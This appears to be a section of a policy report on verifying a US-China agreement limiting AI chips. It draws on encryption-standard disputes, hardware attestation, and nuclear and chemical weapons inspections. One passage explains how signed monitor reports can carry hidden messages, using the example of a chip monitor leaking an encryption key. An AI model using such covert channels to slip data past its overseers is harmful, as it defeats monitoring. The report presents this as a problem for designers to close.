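WAPI's encryption algorithm was a state secret. Gao writes that the Chinese government gave it to 11 Chinese companies, including Huawei and Lenovo, while Updegrove (2004), in *Breaking Down Trade Barriers*, says 24. Foreign manufacturers could sell in China only through a production agreement with one of these companies. Many of the companies were their competitors, and none had to offer a licence on reasonable terms. The American chipmaker Broadcom feared having to reveal its designs. Intel said in April 2004 that it had no plans to support WAPI.

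The US Secretaries of State and Commerce and the US Trade Representative had written jointly to two Chinese vice premiers the month before. They argued that forcing foreign suppliers into joint ventures appeared to break China's commitments to the World Trade Organization (quoted in Rollins, 2004, *Securing The Future of Wi-Fi*). Rollins worked for an industry lobby that opposed WAPI, but the quotation is from the letter.

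China also had few products ready to replace foreign ones. Only one Chinese company, Founder, had certified WAPI equipment by April 2004. Chinese officials told Gao that Founder's base stations didn't work with existing Wi-Fi and cost too much to make.

On 21 April 2004, at a meeting of the two countries' trade commission, China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely, according to the record published by USTR, the American trade office. In return, Gao reports, the United States promised to ease some restrictions on high-tech exports and to support China's bid for "market economy status", which would have given Chinese exporters more protection in trade disputes. So Washington has offered looser export controls for a change in a Chinese hardware rule before. But removing an obstacle to American sales was a much smaller concession than accepting inspections would be, and the United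 States never granted China market economy status.

#### The vote at ISO

China next asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, to adopt WAPI. It competed with 802.11i, an improved Wi-Fi security standard from the IEEE, an engineering association based in the United States. The United States denied visas to three of China's five delegates to a November 2004 meeting in Florida. The Chinese delegation walked out of the next meeting, in Frankfurt, after the organisers took WAPI off the agenda.

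The ballot on WAPI ran from 7 October 2005 to 7 March 2006, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Specifications for Enhanced Security* (2005). Gao reports that WAPI got 8 of 30 votes and 802.11i got 24 of 31. A notice from the Chinese standards group, posted by CERNET, China's education and research network, also gives 8 and 24 votes in favour. InformationWeek reported 22% support for WAPI and 86% for 802.11i, but didn't explain which votes it counted.

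Some voters said WAPI's secret algorithm might hide a backdoor and that its development had been closed. The IEEE 802.11 Working Group's *Fast Track Executive Summary Letter* (2006) had urged them to reject WAPI on similar grounds. It contrasted WAPI with 802.11i, which more than 500 engineers from about 30 countries had helped to write. It also said non-Chinese companies had tried for two years to buy a WAPI device and failed.

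Besides its secrecy, WAPI was handicapped by its incompatibility with the more than 200 million devices that, by the IEEE's count, could already use the IEEE's standard. China complained of unfair lobbying and appealed twice, and some other ISO members also remarked on how hard the IEEE had lobbied.

China kept WAPI for domestic use. In December 2005 it told government offices to give priority to Chinese wireless technology. In 2009 the China National Body told ISO that China would not adopt 802.11i because of its "security loopholes". China proposed WAPI again in 2010 and withdrew it in 2011.

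China published the secret algorithm in 2006, allowing cryptographers around the world to study it. Under the name SM4, it became part of an ISO encryption standard in 2021. Publication may not be the only reason the outcome differed from the earlier decision, because a different committee considered the algorithm after fifteen years of public study. But the case shows that ISO's members will accept a cipher from the Chinese state when they can examine it.

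### Simon and Speck

The NSA later had a similar defeat at ISO. The agency's reputation had suffered from Dual_EC_DRBG, a method it designed for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. The method uses two published constants, and anyone who knew a secret mathematical relationship between them could predict its output. Ashur and Luykx note in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* that ISO standardised the method in November 2005, before NIST did. Documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened suspicions that the NSA had deliberately built in the weakness.

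In the summer of 2013, the NSA published two families of ciphers, Simon and Speck, for devices with little computing power. The United States proposed them to ISO in 2014. Approval would have added them to a list of ciphers that manufacturers could choose from, so no country would have had to use them. In the first consultation, the United States and Russia supported the proposal, while Germany and Norway opposed it.

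Unlike the ciphers in WAPI and Clipper, these were public from the start. The objectors wanted to know how the NSA had designed them and which attacks it had tried on them. NSA employees who had helped design the ciphers were also editing the proposal, and at first they argued that explaining the design wasn't their job. They produced an explanation in 2017, but it mostly cited outside research.

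Much of the dispute was about the security margin. A cipher repeats a simple scrambling step, called a round, many times, and the margin is the share of rounds that the best known attack can't reach. The NSA said the margins averaged around 30% and were always above 25%. Experts on the committee used the NSA's own figures to calculate margins of 12.5% to 27.8% for all but one version of Simon, and at most 18.2% for Speck. The NSA's editors replied that the experts had misread the document, and later reduced one of the estimates behind the calculation.

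National bodies voted three times on whether to proceed. ISO aims for consensus but may accept two-thirds support when consensus is in doubt.

| Ballot discussed at | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton, April 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Berlin, October 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Wuhan, April 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The Berlin result passed the two-thirds mark, but the committee decided that serious opposition remained. In Wuhan, eight of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue it and four abstained.

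The NSA had told the committee in writing that it knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers. But in Berlin its editors wouldn't say whether the agency knew of attacks that academics had not yet published. Tomer Ashur, who represented Belgium, said the Russians and Chinese were "much more cooperative in addressing concerns", in remarks quoted by East Carolina University. Neal Ziring of the NSA replied that the agency's analysts and outside academics had studied the ciphers for years and that they were secure.

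The committee found no backdoor and said its decision was not a judgement on the ciphers' quality. Another part of ISO approved them that November for radio tags, such as those that track goods, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. The main objection was that the NSA asked others to take its word. Germany, Norway and Belgium are American allies, and Chinese officials would have stronger reasons to demand a full explanation.

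### The Trusted Platform Module

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip found in most new personal computers. It stores secret keys and can report what software a computer started with. Microsoft, Intel and other mostly American companies founded the industry association behind it, the Trusted Computing Group. The report works like this:

1. Before each start-up program runs, the computer calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
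2. The chip combines that code with the value already in its memory: new value = hash(old value, program's code).
3. A verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the final value.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the value with the one that approved software would produce.

Each value depends on the one before, so a program that starts later can't erase the evidence of an earlier one.

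ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) as standard ISO/IEC 11889 in 2009, according to the Trusted Computing Group. That version relied on RSA, a signature method invented at an American university, and SHA-1, a hash designed by the NSA. Chinese rules on commercial encryption favoured state-approved algorithms, and in 2007 China's cryptography authority had published specifications for a separate chip, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which did a similar job using Chinese algorithms. Computer makers selling in both markets had to deal with two incompatible chips.

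The next version, TPM 2.0, made the algorithms interchangeable. In the steps above, the hash can be the American SHA-256 or China's SM3, and the signature can use RSA or China's SM2. Microsoft calls this "cryptographic agility" and notes that it also makes a weak algorithm easier to replace. Manufacturers can also choose which of the chip's functions to include, according to the trade magazine Intelligent CISO.

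According to the Trusted Computing Group (2015), China voted for TPM 2.0, along with countries including Australia, France, Japan and South Korea. ISO and the IEC made it available on 15 December 2015 as a new edition of their standard (Trusted Computing Group's *TCG TPM 2.0 Library Spec now available from ISO and the IEC*). A further edition reached the draft stage on 21 July 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026).

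Each manufacturer certifies its own TPMs, so no single organisation holds the keys to all of them. Each verifier decides which manufacturers to trust, so an American bank can reject computers with Chinese-made TPMs, and a Chinese ministry can reject those with American ones. This freedom made the standard easier for China to support, but it also means the 2015 vote did not commit either government to trusting the other's chips.

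### What made the difference

| Standard | Choice of algorithm | Was the design public? | Who controlled access | Who stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | No | No | American government | Mainly American police and intelligence agencies |
| WAPI | No | No, until 2006 | Chinese government and its chosen companies | Those companies |
| Simon and Speck | Yes | Yes, but not the full reasoning | Nobody | Makers of cheap devices |
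| TPM 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Each manufacturer, for its own chips | Computer makers in many countries |

TPM 2.0 had every advantage in the table, and Clipper and WAPI had none. But four cases are too few to show which advantage mattered most, or whether a standard needs all of them. Clipper was also a surveillance measure, and WAPI challenged a technology that millions of people already used.

Simon and Speck are the most useful comparison because they failed despite having most of the same advantages. Manufacturers could ignore them, anyone could read the designs, and nobody held a master key. Publishing the designs was not enough because the designer had a history of sabotage and wouldn't fully explain its choices. The two governments would probably need to design a treaty device together from the beginning, or publish both the design and the reasoning behind each part.

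The TPM's commercial benefit may be its hardest advantage to reproduce. Its common interface could make it easier for a computer maker to sell in both China and the United States. A monitoring device would add to the cost of every AI chip, and Nvidia and Huawei would gain little from including it unless it let them sell in a new market. The US government could offer that incentive by letting Nvidia sell better chips to China if they carried the device, but the Chinese government's cool response to the H200 makes the value of that offer uncertain.

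### A device that reports on its owner

A TPM usually serves the interests of the computer's owner. It protects the owner's keys if a thief takes the laptop, and a company can use the TPM's reports to keep infected machines off its network. The owner can also switch it off or refuse to send a report. Under a treaty, the device would report on its owner to a rival government, and refusing to report would look like cheating.

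This contrast has exceptions. Cloud companies already use Confidential Computing, described earlier, to rent out machines whose contents they can't read. *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability* (Laurie, Santoro and colleagues, 2026) points out that such hardware can shut out even the owner of the code and data inside it. Companies accept these limits on their own control because customers pay for the privacy. A data centre that reported to a foreign government would be more likely to lose customers.

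Interchangeable algorithms, which let China protect its own computers with encryption it trusts, also help less in a treaty. A treaty device could sign each report with both an American and a Chinese algorithm, so a forger would have to defeat both. That would protect the report on its way to the inspectors, but it wouldn't solve the problem of an untrusted supplier described earlier.

The two governments could agree on every technical detail of a report and still disagree about what to disclose. Suppose a standard form had spaces for a chip's identity, location, software version and total FLOP. China might fill in only the identity, and the United States might refuse to give the total FLOP for military sites. Both would be using the same standard, so they would need a separate agreement on which spaces to fill in. A common format would not have resolved China's complaint about the H20 either.

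### Current work on AI chips

Engineers are writing common formats for AI chips to prove their identity. Much of this work takes place at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes technical standards for the internet. The IETF published its general design for remote attestation in January 2023. Engineers from Intel, Microsoft and Huawei were among the five people who wrote it, so companies from both countries can cooperate on the basic interface. But people take part in the IETF as individuals, so Huawei's involvement is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept.

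The group's work continues. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* page listed nine active drafts in May 2026, including formats for describing approved software and for reporting the result of a check. Other engineers have submitted proposals that deal directly with AI hardware:

- Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati (2026), in *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment*, describe how a graphics chip could prove its identity, software and settings to a protected program before the program uses it.
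- Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, set out a combined report on an Intel processor and an Nvidia AI chip in Microsoft's cloud. The authors work for those three companies.
- Laurie and colleagues, all at Google, propose a standard way for a company to state how far outsiders can check its privacy and security claims.

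The three IETF drafts are early proposals, which anyone can submit. The draft by Kostal and colleagues had no formal standing in May 2026. None of the three has an author from a Chinese company. The drafts also serve customers who want to know that a cloud service will protect their data. Those customers need to know that the chip is genuine and runs the right software, but a treaty inspector would also want to know how much training it had done.

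Google's proposal comes closest to what a treaty would need because it grades evidence rather than relying on trust. At level 1 of its five levels, outsiders can get a copy of the finished program. At level 2 they can also run it, and at level 3 they can read its source code. At level 4 they can rebuild the program from the source and confirm that it matches the copy in use. Level 5 requires a mathematical proof of its security properties. The whole system gets the grade of its weakest part, so if a monitoring device reached level 4 but the AI chip's built-in software reached only level 2, the system would be at level 2.

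The draft proposal lets evaluators decide which threats matter and what grade is good enough, so American and Chinese evaluators could use the same grades and reach opposite conclusions. It also covers only what a company claims in public, and its higher levels would require Nvidia and Huawei to publish software they now keep secret.

### Two systems of certification

A shared device would also have to satisfy each country's rules. China's Cryptography Law, in force since January 2020, requires testing and certification before anyone sells encryption products that affect national security or the public interest. Official certification covers security chips and trusted computing products and relies on Chinese standards. A device that monitored China's largest AI data centres would almost certainly come under these rules.

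The United States has a similar system for government purchases. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use products that have passed tests under NIST's rules, and NIST's approved algorithms do not include SM2, SM3 or SM4. A device that signed reports with both countries' algorithms would probably need certificates from two sets of laboratories.

Double certification could help build trust, because specialists in each country would examine the same design before either country relied on it. It would also slow software fixes. Petrie and colleagues suggested updating the guarantee processor's software about every three months. If either country took longer than that to approve a change, operators would have to choose between running software with known flaws and installing an update that one government had not approved.

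## How rivals have verified weapons agreements

To verify limits on nuclear and chemical weapons, rival governments have had to approve each other's monitoring equipment, count dangerous materials, let foreign inspectors live beside missile plants and find ways to protect company secrets. An agreement on AI chips would raise all of these problems.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews half a century of nuclear inspections. Baker did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI, and later led the RAND study of chip monitoring described earlier. He found no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear treaty, although weaker earlier systems missed serious violations. But he found very few attempts to cheat the strongest systems, so their good record is based on limited testing.

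### Counting nuclear material

The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert material from power stations and laboratories to make them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, each of these countries must report how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors work out whether a plant's records add up:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

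Inspectors then compare the records with the material itself. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they count fuel assemblies and containers to find missing items, and weigh some or measure their radiation to find any that are partly empty. Baker reports that for the most sensitive material, the IAEA takes enough random samples to have a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion.

Inspectors look for the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount with which making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. They need to find a diversion in time for governments to react, so how often they visit depends on how quickly a country could turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The first three columns below follow the glossary, and the last follows Baker.

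| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Usual gap between inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 12 months |

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the principle that detecting a diversion of nuclear material should take about as long as converting the material into weapon parts. Monthly inspections do not meet that standard for plutonium metal, because a country could finish the parts between visits. Some critics think the IAEA's "significant quantities", the approximate amounts of material needed for a bomb, are two to eight times too high.

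Measurement errors matter most at large plants. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it only to within 1%, the possible error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Compute accounting has the same weakness at large data centres.

A significant quantity of chips would be harder to define, because chips do more computation the longer they run. About 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, but about 80 could do it in a year, so inspectors who came less often would have to look for smaller clusters. The IAEA has used 8 kg of plutonium as its threshold for about fifty years, while regulators would have to keep lowering a chip threshold as algorithms improved.

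### Iraq's undeclared programme

Material accounts cover only what a country declares. Iraq accepted regular inspections while secretly working on a bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The IAEA discovered how far the programme had got only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991. Its inspections also failed to reveal secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria.

Baker lists several explanations for this gap. The diplomats who designed the inspections around 1970 expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and thought most countries couldn't build them. They also believed governments would refuse to give inspectors wider access.

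The IAEA began reforms in 1993 that led to a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A country that adopts the protocol must also report on related activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuges. Inspectors can visit those sites at 24 hours' notice and, with some exceptions, take samples anywhere else in the country. They wipe surfaces with a cloth and test the cloth for traces of nuclear material. Using this method, inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran, and Iranian officials struggled to explain them.

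The Additional Protocol is optional, and many countries have not adopted it. Even where it applies, the IAEA depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. For 2021, it had not finished checking for undeclared material in 60 of the 132 countries with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol. Access can also end suddenly, as it did when Iran suspended cooperation after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA could then no longer confirm where Iran's highly enriched uranium was.

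A search for hidden data centres would also depend on intelligence agencies. Baker suggests that IAEA investigations make such agencies' tips more credible than the word of one country's spies. If only American and Chinese officials ran a chip agreement, no neutral inspector could settle a dispute over a suspicious building.

The IAEA's record is also weak evidence of what the United States and China would accept. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises both as nuclear powers, so they choose which of their civilian plants to offer for inspection. Nuclear powers made these offers partly to reassure other countries that inspections would not put those countries' industries at a disadvantage.

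### Living outside a missile plant

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a closer precedent, because two hostile nuclear powers inspected each other. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The Soviet Union had rejected inspections for the first missile treaties in the early 1970s because it feared espionage.

One difficulty was that the banned SS-20 missile looked like the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the two differed in their warheads but not in their outward appearance. The United States therefore kept up to 30 monitors outside Votkinsk, the Soviet plant that assembled SS-25s. Soviet monitors lived near a missile plant in Magna, Utah. Baker describes how the system worked:

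1. Monitors watched the plant's perimeter but could not go inside.
2. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a monitored gate, with advance notice.
3. Monitors looked at the object and measured or weighed it.
4. If they still weren't sure what it was, they could use an X-ray scanner.

The scanner caused a serious dispute. Joseph Harahan's official American history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), says that Soviet officials moved missiles out of Votkinsk in March 1990 without letting the Americans scan them. The two governments had not settled how the scanner should operate, but they soon agreed on procedures and scanning went ahead.

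The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty by 1991, and inspectors kept monitoring the gates of missile plants for another ten years. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. Gate monitoring could not have prevented that violation, because it had ended by then and had covered only one Russian plant. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring, mostly from a distance, was still adequate. Negotiators left gate monitoring out of New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range weapons, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

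Monitors could watch the gates of a chip factory or data centre without seeing the work inside. US monitors at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk could ignore anything too small to hold a missile, but an H100 chip fits in a briefcase. Chip monitors would have to search far more people and vehicles, or rely on checks of the registered chips inside.

Later missile inspections offer a better model for counting chips. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their shape. A data centre's operator could similarly switch off screens and cover cabling while inspectors checked serial numbers.

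The 1991 START I treaty let either side suspend almost all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis, so that inspectors would not give away the forces' positions. The American and Chinese armed forces might demand a similar exception for their data centres. Monitoring would then stop when each government had most reason to fear what the other was doing.

### Instruments that reveal only yes or no

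Covers can't hide everything when inspectors need to know what an object is made of. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to place plutonium and uranium from nuclear weapons under permanent monitoring. The shape and composition of this material could reveal how to build a warhead. Because the inspectors would come from many countries, showing them these details could have violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear powers from helping others to make weapons.

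Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, describes the solution. He headed the IAEA office that ran the project. Specialists first looked for an instrument that couldn't detect any secrets, but found none that would work. They settled on an "information barrier", which lets an instrument take sensitive measurements but shows inspectors only whether the object has passed. To check a sealed container, the instrument would:

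1. detect whether it held plutonium
2. test whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, with at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240
3. calculate whether there was more than an agreed minimum amount
4. display a pass or a fail.

A pass would not prove that the plutonium came from a warhead. The project's planners considered verifying this, but decided that doing so would create far greater security problems.

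The sampling was designed to detect the removal of about 1% of the monitored material, since a larger loss might change the strategic balance. That standard would be too loose for chips. If China had 2 million H100-equivalents, 1% would be 20,000, which could perform about 2×10²⁵ FLOP in a month. That is more than six times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.

By late 2001 the three parties had almost agreed on a model contract. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, thinks it could still serve as a basis for inspections. But new administrations had taken office in Washington and Moscow, and they decided, as Shea later put it, to "call it a success, and walk away". Scientists demonstrated a working prototype in 2009, but neither country has placed weapons material under the system.

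In their final report, the parties said they had found no technical problem that would prevent the inspections. Shea adds that significant practical issues remained. For instance, the plants that would turn weapons material into reactor fuel would have needed designs that all sides had approved. The parties also had to test the instrument with unclassified samples that might be very different from the secret objects it would measure.

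Britain and Norway began a smaller project in 2007. Persbo and Bjørningstad (2008) describe growing support for nuclear disarmament at the time, after four prominent American policy figures called for it in a newspaper article. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a country dismantling a nuclear bomb, and Britain played a country without nuclear weapons inspecting the work. They followed a mock weapon through the process, using radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium.

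The two countries also designed an information barrier together, so that both could examine every part. But they could not fully solve the problem of trusting the device once it was in use. The host wants to keep the device after it has measured a warhead, because it may have stored secrets, so the inspectors can't take it home to check whether the host tampered with it. The two countries also lacked a way to prove that the first object the inspectors saw was a real warhead.

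The "guarantee processor" proposed for AI chips would also be an information barrier and would face the same dispute over who keeps it. Its job would be harder than a plutonium detector's, because the detector measures a few physical properties, while the processor would have to interpret software that its owner can change. One advantage is that both governments could test it on a published training job, with no secrets involved.

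### Hidden messages in treaty data

A sensor's reports can carry secrets even when both sides trust the sensor. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, worked on sensors that would detect Soviet nuclear tests from inside the Soviet Union. American officials needed to know that the Soviets had not altered the data. Soviet officials wanted to read everything the sensors sent, so they would not accept encrypted reports.

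In *How to Insure That Data Acquired to Verify Treaty Compliance Are Trustworthy* (1988), Simmons describes sending sensor data in readable form with a digital signature produced by a key inside the sealed sensor. The Soviet hosts could check the signature but couldn't forge it.

Simmons had found a flaw in this kind of scheme ten years earlier. As he recounts in *The History of Subliminal Channels* (1998), the United States was considering a way to show the Soviet Union how many of 1,000 silos held missiles without revealing which ones. Sensors would send signed reports that American officials could not forge. Simmons realised that the signatures could carry a hidden message.

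The trick works when a message can have many valid signatures. A rigged device keeps generating signatures until one ends in the digits it is meant to send. Ten binary digits, or bits, are enough to identify one of 1,000 silos, and finding a signature with ten chosen bits takes about 1,000 attempts. The United States would have seen only valid signatures while Soviet planners learned from the signed reports which silos to attack.

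A chip monitor that signed its reports could leak information in the same way. At ten bits a report, copying a one-terabyte AI model would take about 800 billion reports, so the model would be fairly safe, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only 26. Designers can close this channel with a method that allows only one valid signature for each message, though both governments would still have to confirm that every device used it.

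### Chemical plants and biological laboratories

Unlike nuclear weapons, most AI chips belong to companies rather than governments. The best precedent for inspecting private industry is the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 with the United States and China among its first members. Ansari notes that the convention sorts chemicals with both civilian and military uses into lists by risk. Al Ramiah and colleagues see its control of ingredients as a strong parallel to controlling chips.

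Under "managed access", companies can protect their secrets by covering equipment, logging off computers and limiting which samples inspectors take, provided they offer another way to answer the inspectors' questions. The inspectors' chemical analyser also has a setting that reports only whether a sample contains listed chemicals. Companies have worked with this information barrier for years.

The American chemical industry helped design the rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied for the treaty. Companies didn't want the public to associate them with poison gas. They also stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out, because members restrict trade in listed chemicals with non-members. A chip agreement could create a similar incentive by restricting chip sales to countries that refused to join.

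By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. Undeclared weapons were again the weak point. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later found that its forces had carried out further chemical attacks.

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the convention's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. This is much stronger than the provision in the draft AI treaty, which would let either the United States or China block an inspection. Yet no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because it would be embarrassed if inspectors could not confirm its accusation.

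The attempt to add inspections to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention failed. After the convention took effect, the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme, which nobody had the right to inspect. Negotiations on an inspection protocol began in 1995, but in July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. American drug companies had also objected to intrusive visits.

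Biological facilities are harder to inspect than chemical ones for two reasons. A country can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample in ordinary equipment, so there is no large stock to count. A company's microbe may also be its most valuable secret, and letting inspectors take a sample could give that secret away.

Counting AI chips is more like verifying a chemical weapons agreement, because inspectors can check a list of physical objects without examining what a company makes with them. Checking a training run is more like verifying a biological weapons agreement, because the evidence may include the model itself. American and Chinese companies already accept chemical inspections, so they might accept a chip inventory more readily than monitoring of their training runs.

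### Where chips differ from nuclear material

#### No radiation

Plutonium and uranium emit radiation, and working with them leaves particles that inspectors may find long afterwards. Chips produce heat while running but leave no comparable trace, so an inspector who arrived after they were trucked away might find only an empty room with large power cables.

Baker replies that inspectors could adapt other methods from nuclear inspections, such as serial numbers, sealed containers, cameras and random checks. Chips also lose value much faster than plutonium, which stays usable in weapons for decades. A hidden stock of chips would wear out or become outdated within several years, although better algorithms would partly make up for its age.

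*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* raises the broader objection that trained experts can independently confirm nuclear measurements against objective standards, but no accepted test can detect every harmful thing an AI system might do. This is a strong argument against a treaty on what models can do. It applies much less to counting chips, which is a physical measurement, as nuclear measurements are.

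#### Private owners

Nuclear inspectors also visit commercial plants, so private ownership alone doesn't rule out inspections. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as the nuclear inspections governments already accept, or less. The IAEA's verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million, the price of 5,000 H100 chips at $30,000 each. Baker's estimate excludes the extra cost of making chips with monitoring features.

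Secrecy is a bigger difference, because an AI company could lose its main advantage if inspectors learned how it trained a model, while a power company loses little if they learn how much uranium it has. Baker is therefore optimistic only if inspection methods can protect private data. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors wider access to make up for unfinished technology, but that would expose more secrets.

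#### Models that anyone can copy

Inspectors who find stolen plutonium can take it back, but the owner of a model trained in violation of a treaty could copy it to another country before anyone objected. Ansari cites research suggesting that unauthorised copying may be somewhat easier to detect for the largest models because their files can reach terabytes. That might help against theft, but not when a government copies its own model.

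Under a chip agreement, inspectors would have to catch a forbidden training run before it finished, much as the IAEA aims to find diverted nuclear material before a country can make a bomb. For a run that takes a month, inspectors would need to check the chips every week or two, or monitor them continuously.

#### Technology that changes during the talks

| Agreement | What came before | Negotiation | Result |
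|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | Signed 1968, in force 1970 | Inspections of declared material |
| INF Treaty | Confrontation over new missiles in Europe | Talks from 1981, in force 1988 | Monitors at missile plants |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s | Talks from 1980, in force 1997 | Inspections of chemical companies |
| Additional Protocol | Discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme, 1991 | Reform from 1993, model text 1997 | Wider access, where countries accept it |
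| Biological weapons protocol | Discovery of Soviet and Iraqi programmes | Talks from 1995, rejected 2001 | None |

Six years passed between the start of the INF talks and the treaty's signature. If AI talks took as long and algorithms kept improving threefold each year, an ability that took 10²⁴ FLOP when talks began would take about 1.4×10²¹ FLOP when they ended. The draft AI treaty would not monitor training runs that small.

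Baker and colleagues reply that a severe shared threat can bring rivals together quickly, and cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Cooperation did follow both events, but working out how often a crisis leads to an agreement would also require counting the crises that produced none.

The first US-Soviet agreements after the Cuban missile crisis avoided inspections. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. Talks on banning all nuclear tests had been stuck since early that year because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. In July, the two countries and Britain took less than two weeks to agree to ban tests everywhere except underground, where tests would have been hardest to detect from abroad. An AI crisis might also lead to a quick agreement to notify each other of incidents,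 but a limit on AI training would still need years of work on inspections.

Baker proposes setting up a modest inspection system early and making it easy to expand. The IAEA began with research reactors and extended its inspections to all declared nuclear plants over the following decade. It could adopt some new techniques by majority vote, but wider access required each country's ratification, which took years longer. For chips, the two governments could let a technical body lower a compute threshold without a new treaty, but this would not save much time if either could veto the change.

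## What the two governments have agreed, and what experts expect

Since 2024, the United States and China have agreed to discuss the risks of AI, to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control, and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The American government says they have also agreed on human involvement in military decisions. None of these agreements requires either country to count its chips or allow inspections, and the two governments have not announced talks on even a modest inspection system for chips.

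| Step | Does it limit anything? | Verification | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | No | None | One meeting |
| Statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Yes, humans must decide on their use | None | Both governments published it |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | No | None | First session held, second due in November |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | No | None | Details still unsettled in mid-November |
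| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Yes, by the American account | None announced | No published text |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two sides issued separate accounts instead of a joint statement. The American side said it had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI, and it wanted the United Nations to take the lead on global rules. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

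Biden and Xi got further in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' published accounts include this statement. It required little change from the United States, whose 2022 nuclear policy already required human control. Neither government could check the other's compliance without studying its nuclear command system, which no nuclear power is likely to allow. They could agree because each was willing to follow the rule without checking the other, so the statement is not evidence that either would accept inspections.

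Both governments have been less willing to join a wider group. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a non-binding declaration, but the United States and China did not.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The Trump administration resumed talks on AI through different officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first session in September 2026, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). They met during trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. Officials who negotiate tariffs may be well placed to trade chip sales for Chinese concessions, but designing inspections would take different expertise.

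Xi visited the White House later that week. On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) said that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. Within hours, the White House announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House didn't define an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed a system for incidents that threaten national security.

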